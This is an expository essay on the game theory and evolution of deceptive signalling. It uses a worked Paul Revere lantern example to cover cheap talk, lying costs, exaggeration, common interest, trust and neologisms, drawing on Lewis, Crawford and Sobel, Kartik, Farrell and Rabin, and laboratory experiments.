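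Számadó reran the simulations with the rivals' larger set of strategies and their payoffs. Bluffing still evolved, though less often, and the outcome depended much more on the fighting costs and the initial population. Populations that began with eight strategies often developed signalling, with or without bluffers, while those that began with a random mixture usually developed none. Számadó argues that random starts are unrealistic because signals evolve from behaviour that was already informative. However, most of the fighting costs tested came from ranges where the earlier study had already found signalling. The results show that a stable mixture of honesty and bluffing is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

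Lying can also fail to reach a stable level. In a model from *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, plants warn their neighbours of attacks through shared fungi. A plant can gain by sending a false warning, because its competitors then waste resources on defence. But selection then favours neighbours that ignore warnings, so false warnings don't last.

### Liars with more than one audience

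A sender may have several listeners and want only some of them to know the truth. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, used this to explain how animals can lie fairly often and still be believed. Their model's main assumptions are that listeners of different types, with different payoffs, overhear the same signal, and that both senders and listeners shift towards whatever currently gives them a higher payoff, which can represent individuals learning or a population evolving. A sender may then do best by not being fully honest, for example to attract mates while deterring competitors.

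The New York Times (2006) described a version with one sender and two receivers. The sender could be honest or dishonest, and each receiver could treat the signal as honest or not. Rowell and colleagues found that honesty and deception could coexist stably, with receivers still believing signals that were sometimes false.

The lantern example can illustrate how a second listener might have this effect, although the numbers here are not from their model. Suppose an honest sexton wants Revere to prepare for the right attack but also wants to mislead a loyalist who knows the code. The sexton loses 1 if a false signal misleads Revere and gains 3 if it misleads the loyalist. The probability of a land attack is 0.8. Revere loses as much from a false alarm as he gains from a true one, so he will follow the lanterns while λ is below 0.2. The loyalist loses four times as much from a false alarm as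 he gains from a true one, so he will stop following them at about 0.06.

If the sexton lies less than about 6 percent of the time, the loyalist believes him and the sexton gains by lying more. If he lies more than that, the loyalist ignores the lanterns and lying only hurts Revere. The sexton therefore has reason to lie about 6 percent of the time, even though this also misleads Revere, who wants the same thing he does. Revere still believes him and is right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if he ignored the lanterns.

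Rowell and colleagues apply their model to male frogs. A male's call attracts females, and he usually courts those that come, but sometimes he attacks. The attacks may drive away other males that sneak in to intercept the females. Females are occasionally harmed, but they still do better by trusting the call than by ignoring it. In territorial disputes, small male green frogs sometimes lower their croaks to sound larger, and rivals don't risk testing them because a deep croak may really come from a large frog. Reeve told the newspaper that the model still needed detailed experimental testing. The frog examples make its assumptions plausible but don't establish that a second audience sustains the lies.

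### Whether a convention can include its parasites

A predator and her prey don't share preferences in the way that Lewis's 1969 definition of convention requires. One solution is to leave the predator out of the population. Male and female *Photinus* fireflies both benefit from finding each other, so their flashes can form a signalling system, and the *Photuris* female exploits it from outside. Fireflies don't have the expectations that Lewis's definition also requires, but human outsiders could exploit a human convention in the same way.

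Skyrms and Barrett's theory of meaning supports this solution. They derive a signal's content from the occasions when sender and receiver share an interest, even if those occasions are a minority. On their view, the predator's glow means that a receptive *Photinus* female is present, so it is false. If its meaning came from all its uses, it would mean that either a receptive female or a hungry predator was present, and no predator could send it falsely. They concede that their proposal doesn't apply when sender and receiver never share an interest.

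Liars are harder to leave out when they belong to the group. A capuchin that gives a false alarm beside a banana may give a true one an hour later. Lewis could allow for such liars by requiring only "almost everyone" to conform, but the share of liars this allows differs from the share that receivers can tolerate. If two states are equally likely and the stakes are equal, receivers do best to follow a signal even when 40 percent of its senders are liars, although the truthful 60 percent are hardly "almost everyone". If an event happens one time in a hundred, 2 percent of liars is enough to make the alarm not worth following at equal stakes, even though almost all senders are truthful.

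## What communication remains when interests partly conflict

The sexton in British pay wants Revere to be wrong, but most biased senders only want to shift the receiver's beliefs somewhat. A financial analyst may want investors to be a little more hopeful than the facts warrant, but still roughly informed. If every sender has the same bias and receivers know it, receivers no longer have to guess which senders are sincere. They can correct for the bias, but senders can anticipate the correction and adjust their messages.

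### A sender who wants a little more

Suppose the sexton now reports the size of the British force. The state *t* can be anything from 0 (no troops) to 1 (the whole garrison), and every value is equally likely. Revere wants to call out a militia of matching size, so his ideal act *a* equals *t*. The sexton wants a militia larger than Revere's ideal by a fixed amount *b*, because his church stands on the British route. Revere's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the sexton's is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Sending a message does not itself change either loss.

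The sexton can't credibly report exact figures in this game. If *b* were 0.1 and Revere believed his reports, a sexton who saw a force of 0.3 would report 0.4. Once Revere learned to subtract 0.1, the sexton would add 0.2, and since he faces no penalty for reporting a bigger number, he would have no reason to stop there.

In every equilibrium of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval the state is in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem, which was itself right.

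With two messages, "small" and "large", let *x* be the point where the sexton switches from one to the other. On hearing "small", Revere knows only that the force is between 0 and *x*, so he calls out the midpoint, *x*/2. On hearing "large" he calls out (1 + *x*)/2. A sexton who sees a force of exactly *x* must be indifferent between the messages, since otherwise he would switch at some other point. His ideal militia, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two acts:

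*x* + *b* = 1/4 + *x*/2, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the split comes at 0.3 and the two acts are 0.15 and 0.65. A sexton who sees 0.3 wants a militia of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both acts. One who sees 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers "small", while one who sees 0.4 wants 0.5 and prefers "large", so no sexton gains by sending the other message.

The split is below the middle because the sexton is tempted to say "large". If the split were at 0.5, the acts would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a sexton who saw 0.45 would say "large", since 0.75 is closer to his ideal of 0.55. "Large" has to cover a wider range than "small", so that saying it about a fairly small force brings out more men than even the sexton wants.

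When a state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length *L*, its average squared distance from the midpoint is *L*²/12. Revere's mean squared error is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. If he heard nothing and always called out half the maximum, the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

A third message is impossible at this bias. Each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole range. A smaller bias allows more messages.

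| Bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Share of the range that the vaguest message covers | Revere's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 1/4, the interval for "small" shrinks to zero, and only the uninformative equilibrium remains. Revere learns nothing, even though both men still want more militia when more troops are coming. The uninformative equilibrium also exists at every smaller bias, so a small bias makes communication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

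The sexton's bias brings him no advantage. Revere's response to each message is right on average, so the sexton's average loss is Revere's mean squared error plus *b*². With *b* at 0.1, his loss is 0.041, compared with 0.093 if they didn't communicate. If he could commit to reporting exact figures, his loss would be only 0.01, but he can't make Revere believe that he will be honest on the night.

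Revere could also let the sexton decide. The sexton would always call out 0.1 too many, which gives a squared error of 0.01. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in this example, the receiver does better by delegating than by listening whenever he could learn anything from free messages.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that the messages in any such equilibrium can be worded truthfully. The sexton can say "between 0 and 0.3" or "between 0.3 and 1" and always be right, while withholding the exact figure. Conflict of this kind can therefore make messages vaguer without making them false. But Sobel also proves that relabelling the messages can turn any informative equilibrium into one with lies in it. If the two messages swapped meanings and Revere knew it, he would learn just as much from statements that were nearly always false. When messages don't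 directly affect payoffs, the model determines how much the receiver learns but not how the messages are worded.

### Exaggeration that receivers can subtract

In practice, biased senders often exaggerate rather than speak vaguely. Brokerage analysts recommend shares too warmly, and teachers write glowing references for ordinary students. Models in which lying is no burden to the sender can't easily explain this, because nothing in them ties a particular wording to a particular state of the world. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains it by assuming that a false report does burden the sender, through penalties, the work of fabrication or a guilty conscience.

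Take an analyst who forecasts a company's profit or loss, a number with no fixed ceiling or floor. She wants investors' estimate to be too high by *b*. If the truth is *t* and she reports *m*, her lying costs her *k*(*m* − *t*)², so a lie twice as large costs four times as much. Suppose that investors expect her to exaggerate by *e* and subtract it. When her report really is *e* too high, their estimate is exactly right. Raising the report slightly further would move their estimate towards her ideal, at a gain of 2*b* per unit, but would raise her lying cost by 2*ke* per unit. She has no reason to change her report when these are equal, which gives

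*e* = *b*/*k*

When *b* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, she overstates by 0.2. The table shows why she doesn't choose a different amount when investors subtract 0.2.

| Her exaggeration | Error in investors' estimate | Her loss from their estimate | Her lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
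| 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

An honest analyst would do badly here because investors would subtract 0.2 from the true figure and end up too pessimistic. All analysts therefore exaggerate, and investors who know the equilibrium are not misled.

This might come about in steps. If investors at first believed every figure, she would add about 0.07. Once they subtracted 0.07, she would add 0.11, and once they subtracted that, 0.14, with the additions rising towards 0.2. They stop there because each further exaggeration carries a larger penalty than the last. If lying carried no penalty, the additions would grow without limit.

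All the analyst's exaggeration is wasted. Her total loss is 0.03, but it would be 0.01 if everyone reported honestly and investors believed them. A smaller penalty for lying increases the waste. When *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the exaggeration grows from 0.2 to 2 and her loss from lying rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

Exaggeration by a constant *b*/*k* requires that the state have no lower limit. Kartik and colleagues also solve the case in which the state can't fall below 0, as with the price of a house. They concentrate on the equilibrium in which a sender whose state is 0 tells the truth, since receivers can't believe her state is any lower. As the state increases, exaggeration rises from zero and approaches *b*/*k* without reaching it. With the same numbers, exaggeration is 0.1 when the state is about 0.04 and 0.18 when the state is about 0.28, so most senders exaggerate by nearly 0.2.

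An upper limit on claims matters more. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) returns to the range from 0 to 1 and proves that senders there can't all reveal the state, however costly lying is. To do so, each would have to exaggerate to set himself apart from senders with lower states, and eventually no higher claims would be left. In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders with low states make inflated claims that receivers can decode, while those with high states all claim the maximum. He doesn't rule out other equilibria but gives formal reasons for preferring these.

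If the sexton's penalty for false figures is *k* = 0.5 and his bias is still 0.1, the dividing line is about 0.76 under Kartik's equations. A sexton who sees a force of 0.5 reports about 0.69, which Revere correctly reads as 0.5. A sexton who sees more than 0.76 reports 1, and Revere calls out 0.88. Revere's mean squared error falls to about 0.001, compared with 0.031 when false figures carried no penalty and 0.01 if he delegated the decision.

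With a lying cost, almost every figure the sexton gives is literally false, yet Revere learns far more than he would from the vague but truthful messages the sexton can send without one. The lying cost also allows communication to continue under a greater conflict of interest. In this example, messages become useless at a bias of 1/4 without the cost, but with it they still convey something until the bias reaches *k* + 1/4, or 0.75 here. If *k* is very large, senders come close to telling the truth.

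### Investors who don't subtract

These results depend on receivers knowing how much to subtract. Kartik and colleagues also consider an analyst who can lie without penalty and cares about the market's average estimate, but some of her investors are naive and take her figures literally. If a quarter of the market is naive and *b* is 0.1, she exaggerates by 0.4. The naive investors overestimate by 0.4 and the others correct for the exaggeration, so the average error is 0.1, the amount she wants.

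In general she exaggerates by *b* divided by the share of investors who are naive. If only one investor in twenty is naive, she exaggerates by 2, so naive investors suffer much more when most others see through the hype. Kartik and colleagues use this to explain why a regulator might force a bank to separate its research from its investment banking. If every investor could decode the research, the bank would have its own reasons to reduce the conflict of interest, but naive investors give it a reason to keep the conflict going.

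The result again depends on there being no ceiling on the analyst's claims, because she needs room for enormous ones when few investors are naive. It also depends on naive investors continuing to believe her after they have lost money. When she faces a single investor who may or may not be naive, she no longer gets what she wants, because an investor who sees through her is less optimistic than she would like and a naive one is more optimistic. She still exaggerates to an investor who isn't naive, as long as she believes he might be.

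Exaggeration is also harder for receivers to correct when only some senders exaggerate. If half of all analysts report the truth and half add 0.2, an investor who can't tell them apart does best to subtract 0.1 from every report. He then underestimates by 0.1 after honest reports and overestimates by 0.1 after inflated ones, so his mean squared error is 0.01. If all the analysts exaggerated by the same amount, he could subtract it and the error would be zero.

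Some reports remain credible even when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender has either an upward bias or none. If the possible bias is small, the sender can reveal low states exactly, because a biased sender would not want to report a low state. The sender can communicate high states only as broad intervals, so an investor can trust a "sell" recommendation more readily than a "buy".

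### How much common interest a signal needs

In the militia game, the sender always wants more than the receiver does, by the same amount *b*. Other games mix agreement and conflict in ways that no single *b* can describe. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, therefore used a cruder measure, *C*, that applies to any game with a list of states and acts. In each state, the sender and the receiver rank the acts from best to worst. With three acts, there are three pairs to compare. *C* is 1 minus the share of pairs on which the two disagree, averaged across states. It is 1 if their rankings always match and 0 if one is always the reverse of the other.

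They generated random games with three equally likely states, three free signals and three acts. Each payoff was a random whole number from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible values of *C*, they searched each of 1,500 games by computer for a Nash equilibrium (the kind of equilibrium used so far) in which the receiver's acts depended to some extent on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. It didn't reach 100 percent even at complete agreement, because in about a ninth of those games the same act was best in every state, so the receiver needed no signals.

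More surprisingly, a few games with *C* at 0 also had one. The researchers constructed a simple example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender's favourite act is the receiver's least favourite in every state. In one equilibrium, the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers A with act 1, and answers B with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. After A, act 1 gives the receiver 4.67 on average. Act 3 would give the receiver 6 in state 1 but nothing in state 2, for an average of 4. The sender can't gain by switching signals either. In state 1, the sender gets 5 from A and would average 4 from B, and in the other two states both signals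 give the sender 2 on average.

The acts then carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the state. (One bit is what the answer to a yes-or-no question conveys if both answers are equally likely.) This is possible because both parties nearly get their best payoff from act 1 in state 1, a shared interest that a measure based on rankings doesn't capture. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter measure that includes this shared interest, but they still found informative equilibria where that measure was 0.

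However, their example shows less than it seems to, because the information that passes between the sender and receiver benefits neither. The receiver averages 3.33 and the sender 3, exactly what they would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always took act 1. The researchers acknowledge that this equilibrium is fragile because the receiver could stop listening without losing anything, and they report that other equilibria at zero common interest are less fragile.

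When the two payoffs in a game always add up to the same total, one party can gain only at the other's expense. A receiver can't profit from free signals at any equilibrium of such a game, because the sender would lose by it and could prevent the loss by always sending the same signal.

A population may also never reach an equilibrium that exists. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, tested this with the replicator dynamics, in which more successful strategies spread. They again took 1,500 random games at each of the ten values of *C*, and ran each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for a total of 15 million simulations. They counted communication as having evolved if, at the end of a run, the receivers' acts carried more than a thousandth of a bit of information about the state. This was very rare at zero common interest, became steadily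 more common as *C* rose, and was by far the most likely outcome at complete agreement. Communication never evolved in 165 of the games with complete agreement, and in all of these the same act was best in every state.

Both studies support the common-sense view that signals depend on shared interests. In both, communication declines gradually as interests diverge, whereas in the militia game it stops at a bias of 1/4. The random games are not a sample of the situations that people or animals face, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often signals can work in real conflicts. A thousandth of a bit is also very little information to count as communication.

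Martínez and Godfrey-Smith didn't check whether play had settled by the end of each run, and with opposed interests it may never settle. Bribed sextons abandon any code that receivers learn to read, and under the replicator dynamics the two populations can keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. If every sexton is bribed and land and sea are equally likely, the lanterns carry information at most moments, because one code is more common than the other, but over the long run receivers are right no more often than if they guessed. The philosopher Elliott Wagner studied how signals evolve under serious conflict of interest in *Deterministic chaos and the evolution of meaning* (2012). Chaos here means movement that follows fixed rules but never settles into a regular pattern.

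A receiver who enters such a population may find the signals useful at that moment, but they won't stay useful in the same way. This is hardly a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires a regularity that people can rely on others to keep.

### Why people tell more of the truth than the theory predicts

People in experiments tend to communicate more than they would if they cared only about their payoffs. Kartik notes that researchers have often documented this "overcommunication", citing Cai and Wang (2006). *Information Asymmetry and Deception* describes a study by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007), who investigated why most of their participants told the truth when their incentives favoured lying. They found that one group preferred to tell the truth and the other cared only about material gain.

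One explanation is that many people dislike lying, which would give them a lying cost even when their messages are officially free. But a cost that grows with the square of the lie doesn't quite fit those who tell the truth. The penalty for a very small exaggeration would be close to zero, so they should all exaggerate at least a little. Their behaviour looks more like the result of a fixed cost for any lie, however small.

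A fixed aversion to lying could have a large effect. If the sexton has a bias of 0.1 and Revere believes his exact figures, the sexton loses 0.01 by telling the truth, because the militia is 0.1 smaller than he would like. The best possible lie would save him only that 0.01. If he dislikes lying by more than this, he reports the exact figure and Revere is right to believe him, so the vagueness and the inflation both disappear. With a bias of 0.5, a lie could save him up to 0.25, and only a much stronger aversion would keep him honest.

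People may instead not reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. Kartik and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Dickhaut and colleagues and by Cai and Wang, in which receivers responded to the same message with varying degrees of strategic sophistication. Some receivers may believe too much because they haven't considered what the sender wants, and some senders may tell the truth because lying hasn't occurred to them. The amount of communication alone can't distinguish this explanation from a dislike of lying. The difference matters because practice might teach people to exploit each other but needn't make them more comfortable with lying.

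Uri Gneezy's experiments give some support to the view that people weigh the morality of a lie. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* reports that he classified lies by whom they help and harm, from white lies that hurt nobody to "black" lies that benefit the liar at the other person's expense. His participants were sensitive to the harm a lie would do, whereas people who cared only about their own payoff would not be. But this restraint weakened as the liar's own gain grew. The aversion to lying that protects everyday messages may therefore fail when the sender has a lot to gain.

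## How distrust by receivers weakens or ends a convention

A dislike of lying can keep senders truthful, but a truthful signal does nothing for a receiver who doesn't believe it. Suppose every sexton is sincere, but Revere wrongly thinks the British are paying most of them. He ignores the signal from the belfry and is right no more often than if there were none. Whether the convention has already broken down depends on whether trust is part of it.

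### Whether trust is a separate part of the convention

In 1969 Lewis held that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness in that language. He added trust to the convention later, in "Languages and Language", for two reasons that Schwarz examines and rejects in *Language Use Without Trust*.

One reason for including trust in a language convention was that the convention should coordinate speakers with hearers, not just speakers with one another. Schwarz replies that a convention requires everyone to expect the others to conform, as well as a regularity of behaviour, and that anyone who expects others to say only what is true already trusts them.

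Lewis also wanted language communities to include people who never speak. In 1969 he counted people as truthful in a language only if they sometimes spoke it, since otherwise they could apparently join every language community by keeping quiet. In 1975 he dropped that requirement and relied on trust to exclude outsiders. Schwarz thinks the rest of the definition already excludes outsiders, because someone who knows no Welsh lacks the required expectations and preferences about what people say in Welsh.

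Schwarz concludes that a convention of truthfulness brings trust with it, except in some far-fetched cases. One is a community where everyone wants everyone to be truthful, but not everyone wants people to believe that others are truthful. Such a case may be less far-fetched than he thinks. A bank wants its callers to be honest but also wants its staff to doubt any caller who asks for a password, because credulous staff would attract dishonest callers.

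In a later post, *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz argues that Lewis's condition is also too strong. It requires hearers to take an utterance as evidence that it is true, but they may think the speaker is honestly mistaken. If someone told Schwarz that elephants are remote-controlled robots, he would at best conclude that the speaker believed it.

Schwarz also found that truthfulness doesn't quite guarantee trust after all. By Lewis's definition, Schwarz's neighbours have a convention of waving a red flag whenever a tiger attacks, because no tiger ever attacks and so nobody ever breaks the rule. For the same reason, they also have a convention of waving a blue flag, which is absurd.

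A receiver can expect a sender to follow a convention almost all the time and still not trust a particular signal. Suppose Revere thinks the sexton hangs two lanterns, the signal for an attack by sea, on one night in 100, and that half of those signals are false. He is then 99.5 percent sure that he won't see a false sea signal tonight. But if he does see two lanterns, he will think a sea attack only as likely as not.

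Schwarz's tentative remedy is to define conventions conditionally. Given that a tiger attacks, people would prefer to wave the flag and would expect the same of others. The definition might then not need a separate clause about trust, but receivers could still end the convention if they stopped expecting truthful signals, even if every sender remained sincere.

### Discounting, ignoring and doing the opposite

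A distrustful receiver can give a message less weight, ignore it, or do the opposite of what it recommends. To compare these responses, suppose that land and sea attacks are equally likely and that a tenth of the sextons are bribed, so the probability of a sea attack after two lanterns is 0.9. Revere can now divide his men between the shore and the road, and his loss is the square of the share who end up in the wrong place. The table gives his response to two lanterns, and his response to one lantern mirrors it.

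| Revere's response | Share of men he sends to the shore | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the signal completely | 1 | 0.10 |
| Discounts it correctly | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Discounts it as if 30 percent of sextons were bribed | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 0.90 |

Discounting the signal leaves its information intact, because Revere still sends more men to the shore after two lanterns than after one. Even if he discounts it far too much, he does only slightly worse. But if he had to send all his men to one place, a growing discount would not change his choice until it passed the limit on liars worked out earlier, and then he would ignore the signal.

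Doing the opposite of what the lanterns signal is far worse for Revere, but it also preserves information, since anyone who saw where his men went could work out how many lanterns had hung. If the sincere sextons notice, they can swap the signals, which creates the reverse code. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) jokingly compares this to the experience of American visitors to Greece, where the word for "yes" is "ne", which can sound like "no" to an English speaker. Revere's response stops depending on what the troops do only if he ignores the signal.

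Distrust can even lead senders to reveal more, if they can withhold the truth but cannot lie. Van Rooij and de Jaegher (2013), in *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents*, describe games in which a seller wants a buyer to think highly of a product but can make only true statements about it. If the seller says the quality is "at least 2", a sceptical buyer assumes it is exactly 2. A seller whose product rates 3 therefore has a reason to say so, and in equilibrium sellers disclose everything. This scepticism works only because the buyer knows the seller's statements are literally true.

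### Why ignoring a signal confirms itself

Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, hiring Sally, who is equally likely to have high or low ability. Both do better if she gets a demanding job when her ability is high and an undemanding one when it is low. If Sally reports her ability honestly and Rayco believes her, her average payoff is 1.5 and Rayco's is 2.

If Rayco ignores her, it always gives her the undemanding job, which is its best guess. Her average falls to 0.5 and Rayco's to 1.5. As with babbling in the lantern game, neither can repair this alone, because Sally has no reason to be truthful while Rayco ignores her, and Rayco has no reason to listen while she talks at random. *Signaling Games* (2007) concludes more generally that free communication can break down completely even when the parties have identical interests.

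Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd among people who share a language. Such people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Sally has no reason to lie, so Rayco should believe her. Farrell and Rabin call this reasoning "confident introspection". It is most convincing when two people meet for the first time and know each other's interests. A receiver whom other senders have deceived may not know that this sender's interests match his own.

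Distrust can also make a sincere sender careless. In the original lantern game, a sexton's expected loss from a false signal equals the probability that Revere believes it. If that probability falls to 0.05, so does the expected loss, and a sexton who finds it a nuisance to go out and look for the troops may choose the number of lanterns without looking. His signals would then be unreliable, and receivers who had no good reason to ignore him before would have one.

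### What it costs to send and to listen

Small costs can end a convention before trust disappears entirely. Suppose that land and sea are equally likely, that hanging lanterns costs the sexton 0.05 in effort, and that an empty belfry tells receivers nothing. A receiver who believes a sincere signal is certain to take the right act, instead of being right half the time, so each receiver who listens is worth 0.5 to the sender. If a share *q* of receivers listen, sending is worthwhile only when

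0.5*q* > 0.05, which means *q* > 0.1

Sincere senders therefore stop once fewer than 10 percent of receivers listen.

Receivers have a similar limit. If attending to a signal lowers the payoff by 0.1 and a share λ of signals are false, a receiver who follows them gets 1 − λ − 0.1, while one who ignores them gets 0.5. Receivers therefore stop listening when 40 percent of signals are false. Without the 0.1 reduction, the limit would be 50 percent. The reduction matters more when one state is likelier than the other. If the probability of land is 0.8, it halves the limit from 20 percent to 10 percent.

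These limits can work together. Imagine 100 senders, 20 of whom always lie. When all of them send, 20 percent of signals are false, and receivers gain by listening. Suppose some receivers then lose interest for unrelated reasons, and the 50 of the 80 sincere senders who find sending most troublesome give up. Although nobody has become less honest, the 20 liars now produce 40 percent of the remaining signals, which is enough to drive away everyone else.

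Liars may also keep sending after sincere senders have stopped. If sincere senders stop when only 10 percent of receivers believe them, a liar who gains five times as much from each believing receiver will continue until only 2 percent do. Between those two levels, only liars are sending, so any receiver who believes a signal is wrong.

Signalling also depends on what receivers can do without the signal. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, found that giving receivers a more realistic set of responses makes signalling significantly less likely to evolve. They were addressing a concern raised by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Vervet monkeys respond differently to leopards and eagles, so they need to know which one is coming, but hedgehogs roll into a ball whatever the threat, which works moderately well and requires no information.

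Their simulations used Lewis's game but also gave the receiver a safe act with a fixed payoff between 0 and 1. With two equally likely states, some populations moved away from signalling once the safe act's payoff exceeded 0.5, the average payoff from guessing. The model had no liars. If it did, a receiver with a safe act worth 0.8 would follow the signal only while fewer than 20 percent of senders lied.

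Brusse and Bruner also varied how fast each side adapted. Signalling became more likely when receivers changed more slowly than senders, because senders had time to adopt whichever code suited the current mix of receivers. Receivers who quickly gave up on an unreliable signal left no time for a code to form. The exact point at which the safe act began to matter depends on details of the model. The simulations also left out receivers who act on one signal and play safe on the other, which is a sensible policy and might preserve some communication.

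### How a new message can restore belief

Once everyone ignores the lanterns, the sexton might do better with a message he has never used. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), the economist Joseph Farrell called such a message a neologism and worked out when receivers should believe it. He assumed that sender and receiver share a language, so the receiver understands the neologism at once and only has to decide whether it is credible.

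Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, state his condition in two parts. Take a new message that means "my situation is one of these". It is credible if:

1. senders in all of those situations would do better if the receiver believed it than they do now;
2. senders in every other situation would do at least as well by carrying on as before.

Suppose Revere ignores the lanterns and always prepares for land. One night the sexton runs into the street and shouts that the troops are coming by sea. If the sexton is honest, being believed raises his payoff from 0 to 1 when the troops are coming by sea and lowers it from 1 to 0 when they are coming by land. He would therefore shout only if he had seen boats, so Revere should believe him. A bribed sexton would shout only if the troops were coming by land, so Revere shouldn't believe him.

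If Revere can't tell whether a sexton is honest or bribed, even one bribed sexton in a hundred makes the plain shout fail Farrell's test, although 99 percent of such shouts would be true. A more convoluted message passes the test: "Either I am honest and they are coming by sea, or I am in British pay and they are coming by land." As long as fewer than half the sextons are bribed, Revere's best response to this message is to prepare for sea, and the sextons who want him to do so are exactly those the message describes. The test is a poor guide to how much a receiver should believe when a few senders are dishonest.

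The remedy also needs an unused message and a receiver who hears it. No signal is new if the sextons already use all of them at random. If listening takes effort, Revere may not listen and so may miss a new signal. If each attempt lowers a sexton's payoff by 0.05, he loses by trying while fewer than a tenth of receivers are listening, so reviving the convention may require many receivers to start listening again at once.

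In some games, every equilibrium can be upset by a credible new message. One example is the militia game from the previous section, with the sexton's bias at 0.1. When the sexton says "large", Revere calls out 0.65 of the maximum, but a sexton who sees nearly the whole garrison wants more. If he could say "above 0.63" and be believed, Revere would call out about 0.82, and exactly the sextons who saw a force above 0.63 would prefer this. The message is therefore credible and upsets the equilibrium, but at this bias no equilibrium with three messages exists to replace it. The economist Matthew Rabin objected that Farrell's test rules out too many equilibria, and *Signaling Games* finds his argument convincing.

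A credible new message can also end communication. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco will pay her more as a manager if she hasn't already told it which. An equilibrium in which she reveals the answer lasts only if Rayco misinterprets every refusal to answer as naming one of the tasks. But Sally can say "I won't tell you" in plain English, and she gains by saying it whichever task is the right one.

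Lai and Lim tested this kind of case in the laboratory. In both of their games, one of two equally likely states holds. If the sender reveals which one, he gets 20 and the receiver gets 30. If the receiver learns nothing, she takes a safe act that gives her 20 and the sender 30 on average. In the first game, the safe act gives the sender 30 in either state, so "I won't tell you" is credible. In the second game, it gives him 50 in one state and 10 in the other. He would want to withhold the truth only in the state where he gets 50, so the receiver could infer the state from his refusal to tell her.

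Participants played 20 rounds with either two messages or three, the third serving as the neologism. They kept to the revealing equilibrium more often when no credible new message could upset it. Receivers also seemed to understand when senders had a reason to depart from it. In further sessions, Lai and Lim used meaningless symbols as messages and added a third symbol halfway through. By then, most groups had given the first two symbols distinct meanings. The third symbol disrupted a smaller share of those groups in the game where Farrell's test predicted no disruption.

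The experiment supports Farrell's account of which messages people find credible. It is only indirect evidence that a new message can revive a signal people have stopped believing, because receivers in the experiment had been listening to senders, and the new message let senders stop informing them.

### How receivers reread offers when senders compete

Receivers may also keep using the old words but interpret them differently. Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied this with promises of money in *Communication in context*. In one treatment, a sender told a receiver, "If you decide to play with me, I will give you x dollars." If the receiver declined, each got $2. If he accepted, the sender divided $10 between them in whole dollars and didn't have to keep her promise.

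By Farrell and Rabin's standards, such a promise is not credible. A selfish sender wants the receiver to believe it whether or not she will keep it, and his belief gives her no new reason to keep it. A receiver who applied this reasoning would ignore all offers.

In the other treatment, two senders made private offers to the same receiver, who could play with one of them or neither. The sender he didn't choose got $2. Pairings were anonymous. Students at New York University played eight rounds with new partners each time, and the researchers also ran a one-round version online for smaller sums.

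| Mean offer, out of $10 | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first round | 4.80 | 5.60 |
| Laboratory, all rounds | 4.90 | 5.90 |
| Online, rescaled | 4.75 | 5.15 |

Competition raised the offers but did not significantly change what senders handed over, what receivers expected to get or how often receivers agreed to play. Receivers neither took the higher offers literally nor lost trust in the senders. The laboratory participants never learned during the experiment whether senders had kept their word, so receivers must have adjusted to the senders' situation rather than to broken promises they had experienced.

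Casella and colleagues found that the meaning of a $6 offer changed most clearly. With one sender, such offers were rare, and more than half of the senders who made them handed over nothing. With two senders, they were common, fewer than 20 percent of the senders who made them gave nothing, and receivers got about as much from them on average as from offers of $5.

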